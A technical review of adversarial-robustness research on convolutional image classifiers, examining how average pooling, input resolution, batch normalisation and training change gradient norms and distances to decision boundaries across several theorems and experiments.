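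The four pixels illustrate the difference from the gradient theorem. Without pooling, suppose each pixel has its own random weight, with variance ¼. With pooling, suppose the mean has one random weight, with variance 1. A uniform perturbation of length 1 (½ at every pixel) typically moves the output by ½ in both cases. A perturbation of the same length whose four entries add up to zero also typically moves the unpooled output by ½, but it has no effect on the mean. Averaging therefore removes the effect of three of the four independent directions and leaves the effect of the fourth unchanged. The squared length of the gradient sums the squared effects of all four directions, so it falls to a quarter. M depends on the effect of the most effective fixed direction, relative to the output. That effect is unchanged, so M doubles if the pixels are independent and the output halves.

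An attacker who knows the weights can follow the gradient, so the relevant measure of robustness to that attacker is the ratio |f| / ‖∇f‖₂. In the toy example, this ratio never falls when ρ is zero or positive. The factor M therefore seems to understate the robustness of pooled networks, at least to l2 attacks, although no theorem yet gives a better factor.

### Attacks on random networks with pooling

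De Palma and colleagues tested the predicted scaling on four kinds of untrained ReLU network. One contains average pooling and is modelled on LeNet, an early convolutional network. It has two pairs of 3 by 3 convolutions with 128 channels, each pair followed by 2 by 2 average pooling, and then fully connected layers. The others are a small residual network (one with skip connections), a network with four convolutional layers and no pooling, and a fully connected network. For each input size, they drew 200 random networks and attacked each at 10 random images. They ran several attack algorithms for each norm and kept the shortest perturbation that changed the class.

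In all four kinds of network, the median l1 distance grew like √d, the median l2 distance stayed roughly constant and the median l-infinity distance shrank like 1/√d, as the theorem predicts. In the network with pooling, two 2 by 2 poolings give M = 4 at every image size, so the experiment tests how distance changes with resolution at a fixed amount of pooling. It can't show whether pooling lengthens or shortens the distance, because that would require comparing the same network with and without its pooling layers, and the four architectures differ in depth, width and other respects. The residual network shrinks its feature maps by striding, which the theorem's model leaves out.

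The test images may also have favoured pooling. Their pixel values were random numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, which gives them a ρ of 0.75 even though they were independent. By the four-pixel formula, one 2 by 2 average would lengthen the distance by a factor of 1.8.

### Adversarial examples that must exist

Other theorems show that the boundary is close. The benchmark is a linear function with random weights, whose output is typically about ‖w‖₂ · ‖x‖₂ / √d, so the boundary lies at a distance of about ‖x‖₂ / √d. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that adversarial perturbations of about this length exist in random fully connected networks whose layers become much narrower towards the output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues,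 2021) proves the same for wide two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to more layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the remaining limits on width. Both 2021 proofs rely on the networks being nearly linear, meaning that the gradient hardly changes over a region larger than the perturbation. This makes |f| / ‖∇f‖₂ a good estimate of the distance to the boundary in these networks.

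Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same few random weights at every position. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, gets around this with a symmetry. If the input has k channels (d in the paper), its values at each position form a vector with k entries. Applying the same k-dimensional rotation to this vector at every position mixes the channels without turning the picture. If the first layer has Gaussian weights, rotating the weights gives an equally likely draw. Feeding a fixed input to a random network is therefore statistically the same as feeding a randomly rotated input to a fixed network.

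If the network assigns a reasonable share of an input's rotated versions to each class, then for large k almost every version lies close to both classes. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how quickly a set fills its surroundings as it expands, which happens very fast in high dimensions. The original input behaves like a randomly chosen rotated version, so it is probably close to both classes too.

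The proof still has to show that each class gets a reasonable share. This is easy for odd activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, for which σ(−z) = −σ(z). Negating the input then negates the output, and when k is even, negation is a rotation, so each class gets half. ReLU is not odd, so for ReLU networks Daniely takes a small random sample of rotated inputs and proves that both classes very probably appear among the network's outputs on it. This implies that each class has a share of at least 1/log k.

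For odd activations, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32) the boundary lies within

τ / √(k − 2) · ‖X‖_sp

of the input, where X is a table with one column of k values for each position and ‖X‖_sp is its largest singular value, the most by which the table can stretch a vector. This value can equal the full length ‖x‖₂, which happens when every position holds the same values, and it is far smaller for noise-like inputs. The perturbation that the theorem guarantees is thus longer for uniform inputs than for irregular ones.

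In the odd case, only the first layer has to be a random convolution. The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as their activations are odd. Average pooling is linear and therefore odd, so the theorem covers networks that pool, even down to a single pixel. With 512 input channels, the boundary lies within 48% of the input's length with 95% probability, at any resolution and with any amount of average pooling. The gradient theorem allows the gradient of such a network to become arbitrarily small as the resolution grows, but the distance to the boundary can't increase correspondingly.

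The theorem gives no useful guarantee for ordinary images. It excludes odd numbers of channels, and these images have three colour channels. Even if that restriction is ignored, the square root equals 1 when k = 3, and the stated probability is positive only when τ is above 4.7. The guaranteed distance is then at least 2.7 times the length of the image, whereas reversing the sign of every pixel value flips the answer of an odd network at a distance of only 2 lengths. The ReLU version also requires many channels and a random convolution in every layer, which excludes pooling. Neither version gives a way to find the perturbation.

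### One gradient step in a convolutional network

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that if most input values are not close to zero, a single gradient step of order ‖x‖₂ / √d changes the sign of a random convolutional network's output with probability at least 95%. Here d is again the total number of input values, positions times channels. A random linear function has a decision boundary at the same order of distance.

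Their argument needs three facts, each true with high probability:

- The size of the output at x is at most some constant A.
- The gradient at x has an l2 norm of at least some constant B.
- Within a distance of 2A/B from x, the gradient changes by at most B/3.

Suppose the output is positive. As the input moves against the gradient within that distance, the output falls at a rate of at least 2B/3. Moving the input by 2A/B therefore lowers the output by at least 4A/3, which is more than A, so the sign flips.

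The third fact is the hardest to prove because it requires a limit on how much each convolutional layer can stretch its input. A convolution written as a matrix is enormous but contains few independent random numbers, so the standard results on random matrices give too weak a limit. Daniely and Mehalel instead decompose the input into spatial frequencies, treating the image as if its opposite edges were joined. A convolution doesn't mix frequencies, so the matrix splits into one small random matrix per frequency, each with at most twice as many dimensions as there are channels. The standard results work for these smaller matrices. The probability that any given one stretches its input too much is so small that the sum over all frequencies is still small, provided that the number of channels grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions.

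That condition includes the input layer. One step of the proof fails with a probability of up to 2·P·t·exp(−0.005·k), where P is the number of positions, t the number of convolutional layers and k the smallest number of channels in any layer. For a six-layer network on 32 by 32 images, bringing this below 1% requires about 2,800 channels in every layer. But the theorem allows no more channels than positions, and these images have only 1,024 positions, so with these constants it does not cover such a network. The CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues have 3 input channels and 64 in each layer. The proof also assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result extends to it.

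The important assumption for pooling is that the network contains no pooling and ends in a fully connected layer, with an independent random weight for every channel at every position. Global average pooling would replace these weights with one per channel, shared by all positions. The gradient theorem implies that the gradient would then shrink as the number of positions grows, so no constant B would work for all image sizes and the second fact would fail. The argument would work only if the output shrank equally fast, which is again the question of the four pixels.

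### Far from the boundary because the answer never changes

Bartlett and colleagues proved that their result on adversarial examples does not hold for extremely deep random networks, which can be robust for a trivial reason. If a random fully connected ReLU network has at least d³ layers of suitable width, where d is the input dimension, then with probability at least 90% it gives nearly the same output for all inputs of equal length. These inputs all fall into one class, so no perturbation that preserves the length can change the answer. For a 32×32 colour image, d³ is about 29 billion, so depth alone will not make a network robust in this way in practice.

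Pooling produces a milder version of the same effect, which can be calculated with the ReLU formula in De Palma and colleagues' appendix. An example is a wide random ReLU layer whose values at 16 positions vary independently before the ReLU, followed by pooling that averages each channel over those positions. The values after the ReLU are never negative, so they share a positive mean and their ρ is 1/π, or about 0.32. Averaging makes the gradient 4 times smaller but the output only 1.7 times smaller, so the typical distance to the boundary grows by a factor of 2.4.

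However, most of the output that remains after averaging is the same for every image. This shared mean contributes 88% of the output's mean square, compared with 32% if each position has its own weight and nothing is averaged. Two unrelated images of equal contrast would get the same class in 84% of random networks with averaging and 60% without it. The boundary is further away partly because the network assigns most images to one class.

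Pooling shrinks the part of the output that differs between images by a factor of 4, just as it shrinks the gradient. Relative to the differences between images, the network is therefore as sensitive to a perturbation as it was without pooling. Real images are smoother than this example, and averaging would shrink features that extend over many positions less than it shrinks an irregular perturbation. An untrained network with pooling can be robust in the sense that small changes barely move its logits, and even in the sense that most images lie far from a boundary, but neither implies that it could distinguish images and remain as robust. If pooling has shrunk the differences between classes, the layers around it must amplify them again to separate the classes, which also amplifies any perturbation that resembles those differences.

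## Trained networks compared with the predictions

The theorems don't establish how much of the robustness from pooling remains after training. To measure this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks that differed only in how they downsampled their feature maps.

### The 2019 pooling experiment

The six-layer CIFAR-10 networks described earlier were built from blocks of convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU. The researchers trained 20 each with average pooling, striding and max pooling. They compared the networks' accuracy before any attack with their vulnerability, which is the share of images whose predicted class an attack can change, including from one wrong class to another.

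The three kinds of network were about equally accurate, on a plot whose accuracy axis is marked from 87.0% to 88.5%. The pooled networks were the least vulnerable, as the theorem predicts, without the loss of accuracy that often accompanies greater robustness. However, the vulnerability axis is marked only from 20% to 30%, so average pooling probably lowered the attack's success rate by no more than about ten percentage points.

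Simon-Gabriel and colleagues do not name the attack they used here. In their main experiment on CIFAR-10 images of the original size, they used PGD with a limit of 0.5% of the pixel range, a little more than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. To check whether the choice of attack mattered, they also tried one-step and iterative attacks in two norms, as well as DeepFool, on ten networks trained with different penalties on the gradient. The success rates differed considerably between attacks, but under every attack they rose almost linearly with the average gradient norm. All ten networks used striding, so the check does not show that different attacks would give the same result when comparing striding with pooling.

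Unexpectedly, the gradients grew tenfold in the networks with average pooling but not in the strided ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that average pooling makes trained networks depart further from the theorem's assumptions, and wrote that "understanding why will need further investigations."

### How much of the advantage was left

The published results don't include the gradient norms, but a rough calculation can narrow them down. The theorem predicts that, at initialisation, gradients in the pooled networks are one eighth the size of those in the strided networks. If the pooled gradients grew tenfold and the strided ones didn't grow at all, the pooled gradients would end up 1.25 times as large as the strided ones. The pooled networks would then probably have been more vulnerable than the strided ones, but they weren't. The strided gradients therefore probably grew too, though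 by much less than a factor of ten.

Because vulnerability rises almost linearly with gradient norm, vulnerabilities of 20% and 30% suggest final gradients that differ by a factor of about 1.5. The strided gradients would then have roughly doubled during training. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two, since "an order of magnitude" is a loose measure, but most of the eightfold advantage must still have disappeared.

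Some growth was unavoidable in the pooled networks. In an appendix, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues remark that when a classifier separates the classes by a wider margin, its logits need larger gradients to get from one side of the decision boundary to the other. The size of this effect can be estimated for CIFAR-10:

- To give the right class a probability of 99% when the other nine share the rest equally, a network needs a gap of about 6.8 between the right logit and the others.
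- Between a typical cat image and a typical dog image, the difference between the cat and dog logits must therefore go from +6.8 to −6.8, a change of 13.6.
- If the pixel values are scaled to variance 1, two unrelated images are about √(2 × 3,072) = 78 apart in the l2 norm.
- The difference between the two logits must therefore have an average slope of at least 13.6 / 78 = 0.17 along the line between the images.

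Before training, the gradient of the difference between two logits has a norm of about 0.06 in the pooled network and 0.5 in the strided one. By the gradient theorem, the pooled network can't become this confident about both images unless its gradient norm grows almost threefold somewhere on the line between them, even if the gradient points exactly along that line. The strided network's gradient is already large enough, and training mainly has to turn it in a useful direction. Real gradients point largely in directions other than along the line, so the pooled network's gradient has to grow by more than this minimum, and a tenfold increase is not surprising.

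This kind of growth doesn't necessarily bring the decision boundary closer, because the gap between the logits grows too. The small difference in vulnerability is more direct evidence that the pooled networks kept little of their predicted advantage.

### What the tenfold figure could refer to

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues do not say whether they compared gradients of the logits or of the loss. The theorem is about logits, but most of their measurements on trained networks use the loss, whose gradient also depends on the network's errors. The errors contribute a factor of 0.95 before training. After training, the factor is close to zero for an image the network classifies correctly with full confidence and 1.41 for one it misclassifies with full confidence.

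If a network had 88% accuracy and full confidence on every image, the average over test images would be 0.12 × 1.41 = 0.17. For the average loss gradient to rise tenfold, logit gradients would then have to be more than fifty times as large as before training, assuming they were equally large on correctly and incorrectly classified images. Real networks are less confident, so the required factor would be between ten and fifty. The comparison between pooled and strided networks changes little, because both have almost the same accuracy.

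Batch normalisation in the untrained networks raises a similar uncertainty. The researchers used the PyTorch software library, where a new normalisation layer stores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 until it has processed some training batches. If the network runs in test mode before then, the layer uses these placeholder values and, apart from its learned multiplier and shift, leaves the signal practically unchanged. An initial gradient measured this way would naturally agree with a theorem that omits normalisation. After training, the layer would divide by the real spread of its inputs, which can cancel some of the damping from pooling. Part of the apparent growth in the gradient would then come from normalisation taking effect.

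Simon-Gabriel and colleagues do not state, in the paper or in the instructions published with their code, which mode they used for the initial gradients. The network's layout limits how much the choice of mode could explain. If the pooling layers come after complete blocks, only the first two pooling layers are followed by another normalisation layer. If normalisation fully cancelled the halving at both, it would account for a factor of four, leaving a factor of 2.5 unexplained.

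### Vulnerability and image size after training

The other main prediction, that vulnerability grows with the square root of the input dimension, held up better. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained a separate network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength. The networks all had the same number of parameters, with eight convolutional layers of 64 channels, batch normalisation, and max pooling to shrink the feature maps. For larger images, they spread the entries of each filter further apart so that it covered about the same part of the image at every size.

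After ordinary training, the average l1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, which is eight times larger at 256 pixels per side than at 32. Vulnerability to a PGD attack also increased with image size. The attack could change each value by only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of a brightness step in an 8-bit image. Accuracy without an attack did not depend on image size. The theorem does not cover max pooling, so the √d pattern seems to extend beyond the networks for which it is proved.

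Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no information, so a network could in principle avoid the extra vulnerability. When a 32 by 32 image is enlarged to 256 by 256, each original value becomes an 8 by 8 block of identical values. Average pooling over these blocks would restore the original image, which any network built for 32 by 32 images could then classify. Since average pooling preserves the l1 norm of the gradient, the combined network would be exactly as vulnerable to l-infinity attacks as the smaller network alone. Training could not undo this, because the pooling weights are fixed. However, the pooling would only prevent the additional growth with image size and would not reduce the gradients that the smaller network develops in training.

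Ordinary training did not lead to a comparable solution, but adversarial training came close. With stronger adversarial training, the gradient grew more slowly with image size, until it no longer depended on size. Accuracy stayed almost the same until this dependence was nearly gone, and then began to fall. The best combinations of accuracy and vulnerability were essentially the same for all four image sizes, as if the networks had first reduced each image to its original 32 by 32 pixels.

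Real high-resolution images do contain extra information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs. They merged similar categories, such as all the dog breeds, into 12 classes, and this time made the smaller versions by shrinking 256 by 256 images. Vulnerability again increased with image size in much the same way. However, adversarial training achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the reduced ones, so lowering the resolution by averaging at the input would have discarded details that a robust classifier can use.

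### Gradients on training images and on new images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tracked the gradients during training. After about 50 epochs (passes through the training set), the average gradient norm on the training images fell steadily. It also stopped depending on image size, even without adversarial training. On the test images, the average norm rose and continued to scale with √d.

The loss gradient falls on the training images partly because the network becomes more confident in the right answers, which has this effect even if the gradients of the logits don't shrink. The network still makes mistakes on test images, and it can become more confident in them. This happened with the 256 by 256 images, where the average test cross-entropy began to rise after about 40 epochs even though the test error kept falling throughout training.

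Vulnerability rose along with the cross-entropy, so more confidence in mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Vulnerability counts changes of class, which don't depend on the scale of the logits. The networks had become easier to fool on new images while their accuracy was still improving. Stopping at the epochs with the lowest cross-entropy made them considerably less vulnerable but slightly less accurate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose these epochs by the loss on the test images, which may make early stopping look somewhat better than it would in practice.

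They suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradient properties they had at initialisation. This would explain why the √d pattern reappears on the test images, but it doesn't fit the pooling experiment well. Networks with average pooling have small gradients at initialisation, so returning to that state should have made them very robust on new images. Instead, their gradients grew tenfold. That figure may refer to the training images, but the rise would be even harder to explain there. The √d pattern and the size of the gradients may have separate causes, since training could multiply all the gradients by a factor that depends on the architecture without changing how they grow with image size.

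The published pooling experiment does not include comparable curves, so the tenfold growth could have happened early, while the networks were learning to tell the classes apart, or late, when further training mostly raised the cross-entropy on test images. If it happened late, early stopping would preserve much more of pooling's protection.

### Batch normalisation as a possible confounder

All the networks in these experiments used batch normalisation. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) argued that this was a confounder, a factor the researchers had not separated from the one they were studying. They argued that predictions about untrained networks held after training because of batch normalisation. They report that vulnerability no longer depended on the input dimension once they replaced batch normalisation with weight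 decay. Weight decay, or l2 regularisation, adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss.

Their broader evidence comes from training networks with and without batch normalisation. They used VGG8, a small, plain convolutional network, and a 28-layer WideResNet, which has skip connections. The WideResNet without normalisation relied on an initialisation called Fixup. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The attacks were 20-step PGD with a limit of 0.03 per value, and an l2 version with a limit of 0.03 · √d.

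| Network and data | Batch normalisation | No attack | l-infinity attack | l2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | no | 92.6 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| VGG8, SVHN | yes | 94.5 | 10 | 1.6 |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | no | 87.9 | 52.9 | 65.6 |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | yes | 88.7 | 35.7 | 59.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | no | 94.6 | 20.3 | 9.4 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | yes | 95.9 | 14.9 | 8.3 |

In every pair, batch normalisation slightly improved ordinary accuracy and reduced accuracy under attack, although the reduction was small for the WideResNet under the l2 attack. Batch normalisation also reduced accuracy under random noise. With Gaussian noise of variance ¼ on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 79% to 73% for VGG8 and from 69% to 58% for the WideResNet.

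The l2 results for VGG8 on CIFAR-10 show a weakness in the attacks. A perturbation that changes every value by at most 0.03 has an l2 norm of at most 0.03 · √d, so the l2 limit permits everything that the l-infinity limit permits. A perfect l2 attack would therefore leave accuracy no higher than the l-infinity attack does. Accuracy was 65.6% under the l2 attack and 52.9% under the l-infinity attack, so the l2 attack must have missed perturbations that fool the network on at least 12.7% of the test images. Galloway and colleagues state that they did not intend a formal security evaluation. The direction of the effect is consistent across their tests, but the reported accuracies are upper limits on accuracy under a perfect attack.

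The effect also appeared in networks that other people had trained. Galloway and colleagues attacked four pairs of VGG networks for ImageNet from a public collection, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. Batch normalisation reduced accuracy under the PGD attack by 8.5 to 11 percentage points. Other differences between architectures also mattered. DenseNet121, which has batch normalisation, reached 34.8% under attack, higher than three of the four VGG networks without it. DenseNet uses average pooling between its main blocks, so this result is compatible with a protective effect of pooling. But DenseNet differs from VGG in so many other ways, including its dense skip connections, that the result can't be attributed to pooling.

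The comparison also depends on depth. In the VGG networks that Galloway and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, accuracy under the l-infinity attack fell from 55.6% with 8 layers to 40.3% with 13. With batch normalisation, it fell from 40.6% to 28.5%. Thirteen layers was the deepest they could train from He initialisation without batch normalisation, and even then one of ten attempts failed. Normalisation makes deeper networks trainable, so avoiding it would restrict the choice of architecture.

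To explain this, Galloway and colleagues propose that batch normalisation discards information about distances between inputs, because it gives every channel the same mean and variance within a batch, however different the inputs were. They illustrated this with an untrained linear network and a two-dimensional data set whose two classes form separate rings. The network kept the classes apart at any depth without batch normalisation, but with it the classes were mixed by the fourteenth layer. The illustration uses statistics from the current batch, whereas a trained network in use applies fixed statistics. The harm in a trained network would therefore have to come from what it learned under normalisation, or from large multipliers that remain in its layers.

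*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) proposes another mechanism, in which adversarial images disturb the estimates that batch normalisation makes because their statistics differ from those of clean images. Its evidence is earlier work that achieved very high accuracy by giving clean and adversarial images separate normalisation layers during training. This is more relevant to adversarial training than to the pooling experiment, in which the networks never trained on adversarial images.

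When they tested the √d result, Galloway and colleagues both removed normalisation and added weight decay. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also eliminated the dependence on image size, but they used strong adversarial training and kept batch normalisation. Removing normalisation is therefore not necessary to eliminate the dependence, and weight decay may explain much of the effect that Galloway and colleagues found.

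There is, however, a good reason to change both together. Halving the weights of a convolution halves its outputs and their standard deviation, and batch normalisation then divides one by the other, so the result is unchanged. Weight decay therefore can't reduce the gradient by shrinking these weights. Without normalisation, smaller weights give smaller gradients. Batch normalisation may therefore preserve the √d pattern by keeping signals close to their scale at initialisation, even when training favours small weights. This makes the persistence of √d after training look like a property of particular training methods. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes random weights of a fixed scale and does not involve normalisation.

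The consequences for pooling are less clear. The pooled, strided and max-pooling networks of 2019 all contained the same six normalisation layers, so normalisation alone can't explain why only the pooled ones showed tenfold gradient growth, unless it acts differently on averaged values. Galloway and colleagues varied the normalisation but not the pooling, so their results don't show whether it does. Finding out would require repeating the 2019 pooling comparison without normalisation.

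### Distance to the decision boundary before and after training

De Palma and colleagues compared random and trained networks by the distance to the decision boundary, which, unlike gradients, does not depend on the scale of the output. They used the same small residual network as in their attacks on random networks. It shrinks its feature maps by striding and has no batch normalisation or average pooling, not even the global average pooling that usually precedes the output of such networks.

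They trained it on two binary classification tasks. The first was to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST. The second was to tell apart two arbitrary groups of CIFAR-10 classes, with aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships in one and cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks in the other. The networks classified 99.4% of the MNIST test images correctly and 82.5% of the CIFAR-10 ones. The researchers trained 250 networks and attacked each on 20 images. For each image, they ran four attacks that search for a perturbation with a small l1 norm, and kept the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer.

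On CIFAR-10, training reduced the median distance to the decision boundary by a factor of about three for training images, test images and images made of random pixels. On MNIST, training brought the boundary closer to random images but hardly changed its distance from real digits.

On CIFAR-10, training made a network less robust than it was at initialisation even without average pooling or batch normalisation, so neither is necessary for this effect. The threefold decrease in distance is not directly comparable with the tenfold gradient growth reported in 2019, because the distance also depends on the output, which is usually further from zero in a trained network. If the output became about three times larger, the gradient could grow tenfold while the distance shrank by only a factor of three.

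De Palma and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference between the two data sets. MNIST digits may be easier for a network to place far from the boundary because they have a uniform black background and fill most of the image, whereas objects in CIFAR-10 vary in size, angle and surroundings. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, with accuracy 16.3 percentage points higher on training images than on test images, so they may have relied on noise-like details that small perturbations can alter.

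The learning method may also explain the loss of robustness. Suppose that the true labels came from a random network of the same design. A Bayesian learner would take all the networks that the initialisation could have produced and that agree with the training labels, and draw one at random according to its initial probability. Averaged over all the labellings that a random network could have produced, the result has the same distribution as an untrained network. Its distances to the boundary would therefore be the same on average, and learning would not reduce robustness on average. Real training differs because it uses gradient descent and because real labels do not come from a random network. De Palma and colleagues conjecture that their guarantee could extend to trained networks if the labels look typical of what the untrained network would produce.

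This condition suggests why training might change pooled networks more than others. An untrained network with heavy average pooling gives similar outputs for most images and puts most of them in the same class. It is therefore unlikely to produce the labels of a data set with equally large classes, though a strided network is more likely to do so. Fitting such labels would move a pooled network further from its initial state than a strided one, which would be consistent with the gradient growth reported in 2019. None of the experiments described here tested this. De Palma and colleagues attacked their network with average pooling only before training.

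The trained networks also partly matched the theory. Under the theorem, the share of images with a boundary within a given l1 distance should rise in proportion to that distance for random networks. In the trained networks, this held for random images, except those furthest from the boundary. For real images, it held only in the middle of the range of distances. Few real images lay very close to a boundary, because the networks classified most of them with high confidence.

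Of these experiments, only the one by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied the pooling and kept the rest of a trained network the same. They used one six-layer architecture and images of 32 by 32 pixels. With 20 networks of each kind, chance differences in the random weights are unlikely to explain why the pooled networks were less vulnerable. But the size of the advantage and the tenfold growth of the gradient could be quite different in deeper networks or on larger images.

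## What training changes inside the network

An average-pooling layer shrinks the l2 norm of the gradient by 1/√a whatever the surrounding weights are, so the tenfold gradient growth reported in 2019 must come from elsewhere in the network. Possible sources are the ReLUs, batch normalisation, the size of the logits, and the filters, which stop being random during training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not measure these separately. Other researchers have measured similar networks layer by layer, mostly to study how they respond to slightly deformed images.

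### Pooled and unpooled networks become alike

In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks much like those of 2019. Each network has eight convolutional layers with batch normalisation and ReLU, a layer that halves the feature map after every second convolution, and a global average before the final linear layer. For the halving layer, they compared average pooling, max pooling, keeping the top-left value of each window, and two versions of a 2 by 2 strided convolution. They deformed each image by moving nine control points by up to two pixels and bending the rest smoothly to fit. They then measured how much the values in each layer changed, relative to how much those values typically differ between two unrelated images.

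Before training, the choice of downsampling layer strongly affected how sensitive networks were to deformation, and pooling made them less sensitive. Training largely removed these differences. In the ImageNet experiments, which compared max pooling with a strided convolution, the pooled networks became considerably more sensitive during training, until both kinds were nearly equally sensitive. Ruderman and colleagues conclude that pooling makes a network more stable than the task requires, and that training has to counteract this.

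This resembles what happened to adversarial robustness in 2019, although these deformations were random rather than chosen by an attacker. Another experiment shows that gradient descent alone does not erase the effect of pooling. Networks with different halving layers ended up with very different patterns of sensitivity when trained on random CIFAR-10 labels, and those patterns became similar only when the networks were trained on the real labels.

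The convergence seems to come largely from smoother filters. Ruderman and colleagues measured a filter's roughness by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring weights and dividing by the sum of the absolute weights. A filter with nine equal weights scores 0, and random 3 by 3 filters score about 1.87. Training on real labels lowered the score in every architecture, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A smooth filter acts roughly like a coarser filter combined with a local average, so a strided network can learn some of the averaging that a pooled network has built in. To test whether smoother filters were enough to make a network more stable to deformation, the researchers blurred the random filters of untrained networks, and stability increased.

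### Less sensitive to deformation, more sensitive to noise

Average pooling should protect against noise as well as deformation, but in trained networks the two kinds of sensitivity move in opposite directions. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, introduced three quantities to compare them. Let f(x) be the network's output for an image x, or the values in one of its layers. Let τ(x) be a randomly and smoothly deformed copy of x, and η random noise that changes the image by as much, in the l2 norm, as a typical deformation does. Then

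D = average of ‖f(τ(x)) − f(x)‖² / average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

G = average of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² / average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

R = D / G

where x₁ and x₂ are two unrelated test images. D is the sensitivity to deformation, G the sensitivity to noise, and R the first relative to the second. Multiplying the output by a constant changes none of them.

For extremely weak noise, the numerator of G would be the squared length of the input gradient, summed over all outputs, times ‖η‖²/d. The noise in these experiments is stronger because it matches a displacement of about one pixel, so G is related to the gradient but doesn't measure it directly.

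In untrained networks, R is close to 1. Petrini and colleagues found that training reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks but raised it in a plain fully connected network. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was approximately 0.2 · √R. A low R can come from a small D or a large G, and in practice a large G contributed to the low R. The more accurate networks were more sensitive to noise, and G increased with the number of training images in every case the researchers examined.

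*How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) examines why networks become more sensitive to noise as they train. Networks with lower error had higher sensitivity to noise (G), even when the researchers added noise to the training images. This suggests that the lack of noise in ordinary training images is not the only reason networks become sensitive to it.

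They then measured R across the layers of VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that it fell steadily with depth. A network can reduce R by averaging over neighbouring positions, which they call spatial pooling even when filters do it instead of a pooling layer. It can also combine channels. For instance, if one filter is a rotated copy of another, the sum of their outputs hardly changes when the pattern rotates.

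To separate the two, Tomasini and colleagues randomly reconnected the channels of successive layers without changing any filter. This removes any effect that depends on how channels are combined but keeps any averaging that individual filters do. R still fell with depth, so the averaging matters, but it fell less than before, so the way trained networks combine channels matters too.

The researchers confirmed the averaging by decomposing each 3 by 3 filter into nine patterns, ranging from a constant one to rapidly alternating ones. On CIFAR-10, training shifted the filters of layers 2 to 6 towards the slowly varying, or low-frequency, patterns. It did not do this in layers 1, 7 and 8, where shuffling the channels did the most damage. On ImageNet, the filters in every layer except the first became low-frequency. The CIFAR-10 results were much the same with and without batch normalisation,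 so normalisation does not make the filters low-frequency.

### How ReLU lets noise pile up

Networks that learn to average become more sensitive to noise, even though averaging normally suppresses it. Tomasini and colleagues attribute this to the ReLUs.

The sum of F independent noise values with mean zero and standard deviation 1 is typically about √F in size, because positive and negative values partly cancel. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which raises the mean to about 0.4 and the sum to about 0.4 · F.

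| Number of noise values added | Typical sum without ReLU | Typical sum after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 409 |

The difference is slight for a small filter, but it grows as later layers add up values from larger regions of the image.

To calculate the consequences, Tomasini and colleagues designed two artificial tasks in which every image is empty except for two active pixels. In the first task, the label depends on whether the pixels are closer together than a fixed distance. In the second, the image is divided into patches, and the label depends on whether both pixels lie in the same patch. The pixels' exact positions mostly don't matter in either task, so averaging over a region is a natural solution. VGG networks trained on the first task learned to average. Their filters became nearly constant in the first seven layers, and shuffling the channels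 made almost no difference. Across architectures, the networks with lower error again had a smaller D and a larger G.

The theory treats the trained network as a single channel with equal positive weights. It is easiest to follow for the second task, with one-dimensional images of L pixels and a stride equal to the filter size F. After k layers, each value is the sum over a region of A = F^k pixels, and L/A values remain.

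- An active pixel contributes to exactly one value in each layer, so the strength of the signal does not change with depth.
- Without ReLU, the noise in each value would be about √A and its square A. Multiplied by L/A values, this gives L in every layer, so G would stay constant.
- With ReLU, the noise in each value is about A and its square A². Multiplied by L/A values, this gives L · A, so G grows in proportion to A.
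- Moving an active pixel by one position matters only if it crosses into another region, which happens with a probability of about 1/A. D therefore falls like 1/A, and R like 1/A².

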